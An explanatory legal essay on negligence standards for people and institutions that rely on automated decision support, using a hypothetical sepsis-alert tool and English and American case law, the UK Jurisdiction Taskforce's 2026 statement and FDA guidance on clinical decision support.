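# Negligence standards for reasonable reliance on automated decision support

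## Negligence and automated advice

Negligence is the branch of civil law under which a person or company whose careless conduct injures someone must pay for the harm. Courts in England and the United States developed it case by case, long before computers, and now apply it to people who use automated decision support, such as nurses who answer alarms, pilots who respond to cockpit warnings, and radiologists who read scans that software has already marked. These systems give a person advice, a warning or a classification, and the person decides whether to act on it. When someone is hurt, a court has to decide whether that choice was reasonable.

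In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation on health care, the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case. A hospital uses a tool called VitalSign to detect the early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool scans 60 factors in each patient's electronic record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when it estimates the risk of sepsis at 25% or higher. Previously, nurses screened patients at the start of each shift, using observation and a simpler, less accurate calculator. Mr. Park is recovering from surgery under the care of a bedside nurse, Ms. Dee. Because of the surgery and his underlying illnesses, several of his vital signs have unusual baseline values. He develops sepsis, but VitalSign sends no alert. By the time Dee notices that he is getting worse and calls a physician, the sepsis is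 severe, and he dies despite appropriate treatment.

### The four elements

To recover damages, Mr. Park's family would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty means that the defendant had a legal obligation to take care toward Mr. Park. Breach means that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, which is the level of care a court uses to judge that conduct. Causation means that the breach caused the injury, and damage is the injury itself.

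Duty and injury are easy to establish, at least against the hospital and its nurse, because they plainly owed their patient care and he died. Causation is less certain. The family would say that closer observation would have saved him, but the old screen was less accurate than VitalSign and was done once a shift, so it might have missed him too. Mello raises this difficulty for any field in which clinicians do better with AI than without it, since it is not obvious that the patient would have escaped injury without the tool.

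Automated advice matters most to the element of breach. A plaintiff who sues a physician over a model's prediction must show that the decision to follow or depart from it was "unreasonable" (Mello and Guha, 2024, *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*). Proof that the prediction was wrong is not enough.

Negligence depends on fault, so a defendant who took reasonable care is not liable, however serious the injury. Strict liability applies regardless of fault, and product liability rules impose it on the makers of some defective goods.

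### What the defendant could have known

English law holds people liable for failing to make a reasonable choice, and a reasonable choice can still turn out wrong. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that courts compare the defendant with a reasonably competent person doing the same activity or, where the activity takes special skill, with an ordinary skilled member of the profession. Jurisdictions differ on how far the profession's ordinary practice settles the comparison. Dee's inexperience would not lower the standard for her, but any special knowledge she had would raise it. If she had read a notice that VitalSign often misses patients with abnormal baselines, a court would judge her as a nurse who knew that.

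Courts ask what a reasonable person could have known at the time. A judge who already knows that Mr. Park died can easily see the silent alarm as ominous, and courts try to guard against this hindsight. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal declined to impose liability for a risk that the medical profession was unaware of at the time. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, the House of Lords held that a remote possibility of injury is not enough, and that the injury must be one a reasonable person would likely have anticipated.

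The kind of harm must have been foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted how it would come about. The usual authority is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), although Berz concedes that *Hughes* is arguably about how far liability extends after a breach, not about breach itself. For an AI tool, the relevant kind of event would be something like "the model misclassifies a patient", and the family would not have to show that anyone could have predicted Mr. Park's particular score.

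Whether that kind of failure was knowable depends on the date and on the defendant. Berz cites a 2025 study by Tanmoy Sarkar Pias and colleagues in which machine learning models of the sort used in hospitals missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. She notes that such models do poorly on atypical patients, including those with abnormal vital signs. A hospital that adopted VitalSign after findings like these had circulated would find it hard to call Mr. Park's case a surprise. A hospital that adopted it earlier might argue that this type of error was not yet a known risk of the tool, and the family would then look for records of repeated failures of the same type elsewhere. Dee does not read the machine learning literature for the hospital, so what she could have known depends largely on what the hospital told her about the tool's performance.

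### Weighing a precaution

Courts decide what precautions a foreseeable risk justified by weighing the likelihood and severity of harm, the burden of taking precautions and the usefulness of the activity. Foreseeability alone does not oblige anyone to remove a risk, since every hospital ward routinely runs foreseeable risks.

The best-known statement of this balance is Hand (1947), the opinion of an American federal appeals court in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Her attendant, the bargee, went ashore at five in the afternoon. At about two the next day, while he was still away, two men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges. The lines of the *Anna C* then gave way, and the whole row drifted until she struck a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her. Two nearby tugs had pumps that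 could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, and she sank. The court had to decide whether her owner was at fault for the bargee's absence.

Hand found no general rule in the earlier cases and explained why there could not be one. The owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A defendant who omits a precaution is negligent when

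B < P × L

that is, when the precaution would have cost less than the loss multiplied by its probability.

Hand used the formula to show which facts mattered, without putting numbers into it. The danger is greater when a storm threatens, or in a crowded harbor where tugs constantly shift the barges about. Against this he weighed the bargee's need to go ashore at times, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". His narrow holding was that in those waters, in the short days of January and at the height of wartime traffic, it was fair to require a bargee on board during the working hours of daylight unless he had some excuse. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

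English courts weigh the same considerations without using Hand's formula. Berz describes their approach as a framework for reasoned judgment, and she treats the formula as an aid to analysis that is not part of English doctrine. English courts also separately consider the usefulness of the activity, which is not one of Hand's three variables. In *Bolton*, for example, the law did not require people to stop playing cricket to remove a very small risk.

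Invented figures can illustrate how the formula would apply to Mr. Park's ward. Suppose that keeping the old screen alongside VitalSign costs $40 of nursing time per patient, and that a court values a death at $3 million. Because VitalSign already catches most cases, the relevant probability is the extra chance that keeping the screen prevents a death. If that chance is 1 in 200,000 for an ordinary patient, the expected saving is $15 and the hospital may drop the screen. If it is 1 in 5,000 for a patient with abnormal baselines, the expected saving is $600 and the hospital should keep the screen for such patients. If one in a hundred patients on the ward has abnormal baselines, the average saving is about $21 per patient. This is still below $40, so a hospital that looked only at the average would drop the screen for everyone, including Mr. Park.

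Berz doubts that anyone can do this calculation for a real AI system. The formula needs inputs that are reasonably knowable, and clinicians seldom know how often a system errs on patients like theirs, or whether relying on it leads to better outcomes than using their own judgment. She also objects that a standard built on aggregate accuracy can sacrifice small groups of patients for the benefit of the majority. This second objection seems weaker, because in the example the formula protects the minority once someone has measured the tool's performance on them separately. A hospital or developer that could have made that measurement at little expense may have to explain why it did not.

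### Following wrong advice and overriding right advice

Dee relied on VitalSign, meaning she acted on its output (here, its silence) without independently confirming that it was right. The output was wrong. Suppose instead that the tool had sent an alert and Dee, who had seen many patients look unwell after surgery, had dismissed it. That would have been an override, a decision to act against a system's output or to ignore it. Mr. Park would still have died, and his family would have had just as much reason to sue.

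Courts have to consider both errors, following wrong advice and overriding correct advice, because people will try to avoid whichever one makes them liable. If the law penalized only those who follow wrong advice, a prudent nurse would disregard the tool or repeat all of its work, a prudent hospital would not buy it, and patients would lose the benefit of its correct warnings. If the law penalized only overrides, the nurse's safest choice would be to follow the tool even when the patient's condition plainly contradicted it. That would reinforce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants.

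No alarm threshold can eliminate both missed cases and false alarms. Taken at face value, VitalSign's 25% threshold means that a patient with a 24% risk of sepsis triggers no alert, so the absence of an alert was never an assurance that Mr. Park was well. It also means that three in four alerts sent at exactly 25% concern patients who do not have sepsis. A lower threshold would catch more cases but produce more false alarms, and so more occasions on which a nurse would be right to override. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more cases.

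Most discussion has concentrated on reliance on automated advice, but lawyers now also take seriously the error of failing to use it. Mello and Guha point out that older forms of decision support have helped hospitals to prevent injuries, and that excessive fear of liability can hold back adoption. They suggest that not adopting a tool could eventually be seen as a harmful decision. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the statement accepts that a professional can breach a duty by not using AI if a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism should have used it in that context. The statement's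 example, which the law firm Clyde & Co describes in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), is a radiologist who does not use a system that is effective at identifying tumours. The statement does not bind any court, but it may well carry weight, since courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier work on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* by Whittaker, one of the experts whom the drafters consulted.

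Failing to use a tool differs somewhat from overriding one already in use, because a decision not to adopt it may rest on cost or training rather than a judgment about a patient. Berz considers both and resists the idea that a system's superior accuracy alone creates a duty to follow its recommendations. On her account, a doctor who follows an officially endorsed tool ordinarily acts reasonably, but the justification weakens when the tool is used outside its intended scope or other clinical evidence contradicts it. A doctor who departs from the tool's advice needs a reason related to the patient or to a known limitation of the tool.

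### The possible defendants

Mr. Park's family cannot sue VitalSign because an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot owe a duty or pay damages. A court has to look for a human being or an organization behind it. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales, traces many of the legal problems of AI partly to this fact. It raises legal personality for AI as a "potentially radical option", but acknowledges that current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant it. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood* (2025) quotes the Commission's concern that "liability gaps" could open in which nobody is liable for a harm. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is more confident. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports its conclusion that English law can largely deal with such harm without a special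 regime.

The user is the most visible defendant. The claim against Dee would be that she acted unreasonably by not observing Mr. Park more closely, given what she knew about his condition and the tool.

The hospital can be liable in more than one way. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence, which is called vicarious liability, so if Dee misused the tool, the hospital would normally pay. It is not vicariously liable for the tool itself, because the tool is not a person, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in *AI and liability* (2026). The hospital may also have been careless itself. It let VitalSign replace the old screen instead of telling nurses to use both, and it may have told them too little about the tool's weak points. *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, one of the American cases that Mello and Guha collected, involved an allegation that a hospital had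 harmed patients by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. English law also imposes a duty that a hospital cannot delegate. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports the taskforce's statement that a National Health Service trust using a diagnostic tool in patient care cannot escape liability to the patient by blaming a defect on the developer.

The maker is often the hardest of the three to hold liable. VitalSign's developer could argue that its product outperformed the care it replaced, and that a nurse always had the final decision. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 American court cases and studied 51 decisions on physical injury from software, including AI, and found that plaintiffs struggle when they cannot identify a specific design defect. Courts have also been reluctant to apply product liability rules to software because it is not a tangible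 object. Some claims get past these obstacles, as in *Lowe v. Cerner*, where the court upheld a claim that the confusing interface of a drug-management program had led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. A developer's exposure to liability is also likely to grow as its system does more without human input, according to the taskforce's experts in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

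A plaintiff can sue more than one of these defendants, and a court can find several parties at fault for the same loss. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand divided the loss from the sinking equally among the barge's owner, the tug's owner and the company that had chartered the tug.

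## Which standard the court applies

Dee, the hospital and the maker of VitalSign could each answer Mr. Park's family that they did what everyone else in their position does. How much that helps them depends on the standard of care. Some courts defer to professional custom, which is what members of a profession ordinarily do in like circumstances. Others ask whether the defendant was competent and treat custom only as evidence. Outside the professions, judges usually weigh the precaution for themselves, as Hand did with the barge. The choice of standard matters most while a tool is new, because the profession's customs may predate it.

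### Professional custom

In England the starting point is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), under which a doctor is not negligent if he followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The patient in *Bolam* was severely injured by convulsions during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctors had not given him relaxant drugs or held him down. Medical practice on both precautions varied at the time, and the defendants were not held liable.

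Courts apply the same rule to other skilled work. If nurses disagreed about whether VitalSign's silence justified fewer visits to the bedside, Dee would need expert evidence that a responsible group of nurses thought it did. The family could not win just by showing that a larger group disapproved. A nurse who dismissed an alert could use the same defense if responsible nurses also dismissed alerts of that kind. *Bolam* therefore tends to protect both those who follow a tool and those who don't while their profession is divided about it.

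As Berz explains, deference to custom helps courts find the facts, keeps a judge's own biases out of the decision and makes results easier to predict. But it also favors old methods over new ones. A doctor who tries something new risks liability if it goes wrong, even when the new method is better on average, while a colleague who keeps to the customary method has a ready defense. Under *Bolam* alone, the first hospital to replace its old sepsis calculator with VitalSign would have had little professional opinion to support it, while a hospital that kept using the calculator might still have had ample support twenty years later.

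In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a case about a child who died after nobody intubated him, the House of Lords limited the rule. Professional opinion supporting a defendant must have a logical and defensible basis. Where the issue is the risks and benefits of a practice, the experts must have weighed them. Lord Browne-Wilkinson thought the rule already required this, because a body of opinion without a logical basis could hardly be "responsible". The claim failed because the judgment against intubation was reasonable.

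Defendants sometimes lose on this ground. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), where a doctor did not refer a patient for available diagnostic tests. Serious harm was unlikely, but it would have been so grave that the court found no logical defense for taking the risk.

*Bolitho* could be a demanding test for people who rely on AI tools. An expert who defends relying on the absence of a VitalSign alert should be able to say how often the system misses patients like Mr. Park and why its benefits justify those misses. It is hard to claim that the supporting group weighed the miss rate if nobody in the group knows it.

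Official guidance is often used as evidence of responsible opinion. In England, much of it comes from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the public body that evaluates treatments and medical technology. A doctor who follows NICE guidance ordinarily has strong evidence of reasonable practice, and in *Price v Cwm Taf University Health Board* (2019) the court expected a doctor who departs from such guidance to explain why. Following guidance doesn't rule out liability, however, because even a professional consensus has to pass the *Bolitho* test, as Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* points out.

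### Competence and slow industries

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Medical Malpractice* (2024) offers American courts a somewhat different test. Restatements are published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, and do not bind courts, though judges often follow them. Under section 5, a doctor must meet the standard of care, skill and knowledge that similar providers regard as competent in similar circumstances. Common practice is good evidence of competence, but under this test it can still fall short.

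Suppose that most nurses on wards with automated alarms gradually stop looking at patients between alerts, though most of them would admit this is poor nursing. Automation bias could spread through a profession this way. Each nurse could then cite the shared habit as a defense under a pure custom standard. Under a competence standard, a patient's family could call nurses to testify that competent care includes looking at the patient, even though few still do. An English court could also find the nurse negligent under *Bolitho*, but only if it found that the habit had no logical basis. That is harder to prove than a gap between what nurses do and what they themselves regard as competent.

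Hand had gone further in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*. Two tugs lost their barges in a gale off the Atlantic coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the masters missed weather forecasts that would have sent them into shelter. Tug companies did not generally supply radios at the time, but Hand held the owner liable anyway. He reasoned that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. American courts traditionally let medical custom set the standard for doctors, an exception that section 5 narrows.

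A hospital that never bought VitalSign would be in a similar position to the tug owner, since in both cases a device could have warned someone able to act. But a radio receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a master could compare the forecasts with the weather he later met. Adopting AI is more of a burden. Berz notes that the guidance for England's National Health Service lists 29 compliance steps for deploying it, 20 of them legally necessary, and a hospital also has to train staff and fit the system into its routines. These costs are mostly fixed. Once the hospital has installed the system, running it on one more patient costs very little, so cost is a poor reason for leaving that patient out.

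English businesses cannot safely rely on custom either. *AI x Dispute Resolution*, a note by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, warns that following common market practice may not be enough if the practice is itself careless.

### The taskforce's statement on professionals

Lavy and colleagues applied these older rules to AI in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026, which defines AI as "technology that is autonomous", as the Law Gazette reported. They did not propose a new standard for professionals. They wrote that reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", and a court will need expert evidence and any relevant regulatory guidance to decide what it requires.

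As an example of negligent AI use, Legal Futures quotes the drafters' case of a professional who does not properly investigate a system before using it for client work, particularly if the system is new or comes from an untested provider. Professionals should also make sure that the system has been tested enough for the task, and be able to explain to clients, at least broadly, how it works. A solicitor who enters confidential material into an insecure system is highly likely to be in breach, as is anyone who "fails to exercise oversight of the AI system's outputs". Oversight may include looking for errors and biases. Clyde & Co adds that a defendant's poor understanding of a tool can itself count against her, since it supports the argument that she could not have used the tool with reasonable care.

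On Mr. Park's ward, these duties would be divided between the hospital and Dee. The hospital could investigate and test VitalSign before buying it. Dee could do neither, but she would have to understand the tool and oversee its outputs. The drafters' idea of oversight only partly fits her work. A nurse can examine a patient after an alert and decide whether the alert makes sense. But if the tool fails to issue an alert when it should, she has no output to examine and could discover the failure only by checking patients it had not flagged. How often a reasonable nurse would do that is a matter for the expert evidence.

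The drafters treat failure to use AI like failure to use any other tool. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists their three examples. A radiologist does not use an AI system that is extremely effective and available at a reasonable cost. An auditor does not use AI to look for anomalies and fraud in a business with so many similar transactions that no human could practically review each one. A solicitor with a large volume of documents to review does not advise the client to consider an AI tool.

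The auditor's case is the easiest, since the realistic alternative is to leave most transactions unexamined. The solicitor need only give advice, which the client may reject. The radiologist's case is the difficult one because a trained human can already do the job. The drafters include the system's effectiveness and price, which makes the case resemble *The T.J. Hooper*, but they do not say how much better than a radiologist the system must be.

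The drafters' wording also leaves some doubt about the role of custom. A passage quoted by Legal Futures asks whether a reasonable professional "should have used AI in that context", while one quoted by Mishcon de Reya says a professional may be liable where a competent colleague "would have done so". Under "would", a court looks at what competent professionals actually do, while "should" gives it more room to criticize all of them. The difference matters when a tool is effective but few people have adopted it. Clyde & Co expects *Bolam* to remain central, so a radiologist who works without the system would be safe as long as a responsible body of radiologists does the same and can defend the practice logically. That defense may not last, because the drafters accept that new tools can change what the law expects of a competent professional.

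The statement is not binding, and the law firm Mills & Reeve quotes its disclaimer that it "is not intended to be legal advice". It may still be influential because of who produced it. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and senior civil judge in England and Wales, chairs the taskforce, and its members include two other serving judges, according to 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published*. The taskforce held a public consultation on a draft in January and February 2026.

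Courts' use of the taskforce's earlier work may be a weaker precedent than it appears. The statement on cryptoassets dealt largely with questions of law, such as whether a cryptoasset can be property, and a judge who agreed could adopt the answer. But whether a competent radiologist in a given year should have used a particular system depends on evidence about that system and that profession. The new statement can help persuade a judge that a duty to use AI is possible, but a claimant would still have to prove that the duty existed for the tool in question. *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Vos, 2026), a lecture given in Sydney a month after the statement was published, presents it as a source of early clarity on liability and cites no judgment that had applied it.

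### Machines that outperform people

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), by Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau, goes further than the taskforce's radiologist example. It argues that malpractice law will require doctors to use a machine in some areas of diagnosis once it is "demonstrably superior to human diagnosticians". This reasoning follows from the ordinary purpose of the standard of care. A doctor who uses a worse method when a better one is available exposes patients to avoidable errors, and a court will eventually stop regarding that as competent.

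They worried that a duty to use the better machine might create pressure to leave diagnosis entirely to the machine, and that over time too few doctors might have the skill to notice its mistakes. They therefore wanted the law to require meaningful human participation in diagnosis.

Some research suggests machines already outperform doctors in certain settings. Berz describes a 2025 study by Nikolas Zöller and colleagues that analyzed more than 40,000 diagnoses of 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85% of the doctors. Groups that combined humans and AI did better still, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. But written cases omit much of what happens on a ward. The result for mixed groups also supports a duty to consult the machine more than a duty to obey it.

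Berz has two main reasons for denying that superior average accuracy creates a duty. One is that users cannot assess the machine's risk. A doctor may not know the details of a drug trial but can rely on the drug having met clear standards of safety and efficacy. Berz thinks approval of an AI device gives much less assurance, and doctors can rarely tell whether its training data represent their own patients.

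Berz's other reason is that the machine may not be better in the case at hand. A system that beats the average doctor may not beat this doctor, since doctors differ in skill and experience. The system may also do badly on this patient. Berz would require a claimant to show that the machine's superiority was decisive for this doctor and this patient, which she thinks will rarely be possible.

The point about this doctor is hard to reconcile with the objective standard that Berz herself describes. Courts use a common standard so that they do not have to measure each person's abilities. If a machine is more accurate than 85% of doctors, most doctors would do better to consult it. A doctor who declines because she may belong to the other 15% should have some evidence that she does, such as an audited record of her own diagnoses. With that evidence, her exceptional skill could be a good defense,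 but the possibility of such skill is a poor reason to excuse every doctor who declines.

Berz also relies on cases about causation, which are less helpful on breach. In *XYZ Ltd v Schering Health Care Ltd* (2002), the court considered whether a statistical link between oral contraceptives and cardiovascular injury could prove the cause of the claimants' injuries. Judges are understandably reluctant to infer the cause of one person's injury from population figures. But a doctor deciding whether to run a diagnostic tool doesn't yet know what is wrong with the patient and has to rely on general rates. Doctors prescribe drugs on the same basis. Statistics can therefore show that it was careless not to use a tool, even if they cannot show that using it would have saved a particular patient.

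Her point about this patient is much stronger, as invented figures can show. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease and 100 of them are atypical. Doctors miss 90 of the typical patients and 12 of the atypical ones, 102 in all. The machine misses 18 typical patients and 30 atypical ones, 48 in all. A rule that doctors must always follow the machine would reduce missed diagnoses by 54, but 18 more atypical patients would go undiagnosed. Using the machine only for typical patients would reduce the total to 30. A court that looked only at the averages would impose the wrong duty on the doctor of an atypical patient.

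That last rule works only if someone has measured the tool's performance on atypical patients and told the doctor. Berz therefore limits the duty to use a tool to cases where a regulator has approved it, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and users know its intended scope, the source of its data and the limits of its performance. A doctor who then does not use it has to explain why. A good reason would be that the tool was unavailable, that it was not designed for such a patient or that the patient refused, but general unease about AI would not be enough.

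This brings her closer to Froomkin and his coauthors than it first seems. They assume that someone has shown the machine to be superior, and she specifies who should show this and what they should disclose. The two positions still differ when the evidence is strong but official endorsement is late. On Berz's account, a doctor could wait for NICE, but a judge who followed *The T.J. Hooper* might decide that the whole profession, including its official bodies, had waited too long.

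An English court would probably be closer to Berz's view, because under *Bolam* it would be reluctant to find a doctor negligent if the profession had not yet endorsed the tool. An American court that applied section 5 would have more room to agree with Froomkin. In either country, the argument for a duty to use the tool is stronger against a hospital than against an individual doctor. A hospital can compare the tool's results with its doctors' results on its own patients, which answers much of Berz's objection about risks the user cannot assess.

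Even a duty to use the tool would leave open what the doctor should do when she disagrees with it. Clyde & Co notes the tension between requiring human oversight and using a tool that may be more accurate than the human. If the doctor is usually wrong when the two disagree, overriding the tool more often will harm patients.

### The lawyer's duty to verify

Lawyers face the strictest current rule. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief that cited fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. The judge sanctioned the lawyers, who had kept defending the citations after the court questioned them.

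The leading English authority is *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which the court heard with *Al-Haroun*, another case about false citations. Lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check its accuracy against authoritative sources. Gatehouse Chambers' *The ghost in the machine* notes that a later decision, *Cork v Smith*, cites *Ayinde* heavily. It also notes that solicitors remain accountable for work others do on their behalf, so a partner who does not verify a junior's AI-generated submission will almost certainly fall below the standard.

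These cases concern lawyers' duties to the court and the penalties for breaking them, not claims for damages by injured clients. They still matter for negligence because a lawyer also owes a duty of care to the client, and Irwin Mitchell's *AI and professional negligence* concludes that failure to verify AI-generated material may breach that duty. The taskforce's drafters take a firmer view. *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026) describes an example in which a barrister files submissions without removing authorities that an AI system made up. The barrister has breached the duty of care and may also be in contempt of court.

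Vos gives the simplest version of the rule, that nobody should use AI's work in the legal process "without human checking", and he makes no exception for better systems. He holds the lawyer whose name is on the document responsible for a false citation, whether it came from that lawyer, a trainee or a language model. According to Hughes-Williams and Brain, he also wants lawyers to keep a clear audit trail of their checks.

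The rule does not allow lawyers to rely on the system instead of checking citations. A lawyer who failed to check would be in breach even if the system invented only one citation in ten thousand. Custom is no defense either, so if every lawyer in a city stopped checking, each would still be in breach.

Courts can be this strict because citations are so easy to check. Before filing anything, a lawyer can search an official report or a legal database and find out within minutes whether the cited document exists. She doesn't have to understand how the AI system works, and the database does not share the system's errors. In Hand's terms, the burden is a few minutes per cited case, while the potential loss includes the client's claim and the lawyer's career.

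Other parts of legal research take more work to verify. The lawyer has to read a real decision to confirm that it supports the argument, and she may have to repeat the whole search to confirm that the system has not overlooked a decision that favors the other side. An overlooked case is like VitalSign's silence because nothing on the page prompts the lawyer to check.

Most fields have no equivalent of the legal database. Dee could not look up whether Mr. Park had sepsis. She could examine him and a doctor could order tests, but examinations are fallible, and some results take longer than a septic patient can wait. A radiologist can reread a scan without the software, but this repeats the work the software was supposed to save, and a radiologist who is less accurate than the software cannot reliably correct it. If courts required full verification of every output in these fields, people would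 either stop using the tools or claim to have made checks they had not made.

Vos recognizes this danger in his own profession. He imagines a judge who receives 1,000 machine recommendations, and he expects that pressure of time and money would inevitably lead the judge to approve them. A human would formally have checked every decision but caught few errors.

The lawyers' rule is therefore a poor model for fields where checking each output takes nearly as much work as redoing the task. In those fields, a court has to consider what the defendant did before relying on the tool, especially whether anyone had tested it on cases with known answers. The court also has to consider whether a warning sign should have prompted a check of the particular output.

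## Whether the tool was fit to rely on

Before Mr. Park reached the ward, his hospital had decided that VitalSign could replace the nurses' own screening. His family can challenge that decision separately from anything Dee did. They can ask whether a regulator had approved the tool and whether anyone but its maker had validated it, which means testing it on cases with known answers under the conditions in which people will use it. They can also ask whether those tests included patients like Mr. Park. Finally, they can ask whether the hospital kept to the tool's intended use, meaning the tasks, users and conditions the maker designed and tested it for, and whether anyone kept it up to date and monitored its results.

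Most of these questions are for the hospital, which chose the tool and holds the data needed to test it. Dee had to know what VitalSign was for, respect the limits the hospital had told her about, and report any apparent failure. Clyde & Co advises healthcare providers to train users before they deploy a tool, so if Dee knew of no limits, the fault may be the hospital's.

### Approval

Berz argues that a tool must be approved before anyone can have a duty to use it, because a court could hardly require a doctor to do something that would itself be negligent. In Britain and the European Union, an outside body must review most diagnostic AI tools before sale because of their risk class. In England, a hospital's use of an unapproved tool is strong evidence of breach, especially if the hospital knew the tool was unapproved, but it does not make the hospital automatically liable.

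Regulatory approval proves much less. Regulators look mainly at safety and technical compliance, while NICE also considers whether a product is effective enough to justify its cost. Approval is also little evidence of how a particular hospital set the tool up or what it stopped doing afterwards. Mr. Park's family could accept that the hospital was allowed to use VitalSign and still argue that it was careless to drop the old screen. Approval is a better defense for Dee than for the hospital, because she had little other evidence and could reasonably assume that her employer had investigated further.

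In the United States, approval can also limit whom a patient can sue. Mello and Guha explain that the doctrine of preemption bars patients from bringing injury claims in state courts over certain devices that the federal regulator has cleared. This mainly protects manufacturers, so the patient's remaining claim may be against the hospital and its staff.

### A certified system with a misleading screen

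*Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022) is a federal appeals decision from the Fourth Circuit about software for entering medical orders. The case against the maker went forward even though the government had certified the software. Michael Taylor, who was 25 and had sleep apnea, had his gallbladder removed in April 2016. His surgeon, Dr. Booth, wanted his blood oxygen monitored continuously overnight, with an alarm if it fell. She entered the order at 4:34 p.m., choosing "daily" for frequency and "once" for recurrence.

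Choosing "once" moved the start to ten the next morning, a default the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy. The order screen still displayed 4:34 p.m. The new time appeared on a second list, where Booth had to approve her orders, but this order was the last of 30, and reading them all would have meant scrolling across several screens. The software let her sign the whole list at once, and she did. Taylor spent the night without the monitor. At about half past ten the next morning Booth found him unresponsive, and he was left with brain damage.

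The trial judge ruled for Cerner without a trial. Cerner's software held a federal certificate for "safety-enhanced design", and the judge rejected the industry standards that the family's experts relied on, partly because the federal program did not include them. The Fourth Circuit disagreed by two votes to one. Under Virginia law, a plaintiff can show that a design is defective because it violates a government safety standard, an industry standard, or users' reasonable expectations. One expert faulted the order screen for not telling the doctor that the software had selected a different start time. Another said that good software warns users about likely mistakes and lets them recover easily. The majority held that a jury could accept this evidence and sent the case back for trial. It did not find the software defective, and the opinion is not binding precedent.

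The case also shows how a hospital and a maker can create a fault together. The hospital chose the ten o'clock default, which made sense for medication. Cerner had fixed the start-time display in its code, so the hospital could not correct it. But the hospital could have tested a non-medication order before giving the system to its surgeons, and might then have noticed that the two times differed. A maker cannot easily test every local setting, so a hospital that changes a setting should test the result. Taylor's family had also sued the hospital and Booth's employer, and that case settled.

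### The FDA's independent-review rule

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support tools from that category, depending partly on whether users can check a tool's reasoning. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the exclusion. The agency revised this non-binding guidance on January 6, 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley, the revision uses the same statutory test as before.

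Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
- It works with medical information such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

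To satisfy the last condition, the FDA recommends that makers state the intended users and patients and the information the software needs, and explain in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. A doctor should be able to tell whether the data represent her patients and where performance is untested or highly variable. For each patient, the software should also show relevant unknowns, such as missing or corrupted data.

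In one of the agency's examples, a program lists treatments for advanced kidney disease. It can be exempt because it identifies the guidelines it applies, shows how the patient matches their criteria and reports missing information. In another, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is a device because its maker doesn't adequately disclose which information it uses, how independent the validation data were or which variables drove a recommendation. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but a doctor can't tell from that whether the results apply to her patients.

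VitalSign would also be a device, because the FDA includes software that analyzes patient information to detect sepsis and raise an alarm. The agency reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for an alarm. It also says automation bias increases under time pressure and can cause people to miss a problem because nothing prompted them to act, as happened to Dee. The National Law Review reported that the agency's January revision removed most of the language that made software for urgent decisions automatically fail the condition about professional judgment. Urgency now counts mainly under the condition about independent review.

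This rule determines what the FDA regulates, and a court would not have to treat it as the standard of care, but its logic is still useful in a negligence case. Exempt software may reach a doctor without FDA review because she is supposed to be able to review the basis for each recommendation herself. If she follows a recommendation without looking at its basis, she skips the safeguard that justified the exemption. Dee could not have reviewed VitalSign's reasoning, so more of the responsibility for the tool's fitness falls on the maker and the hospital.

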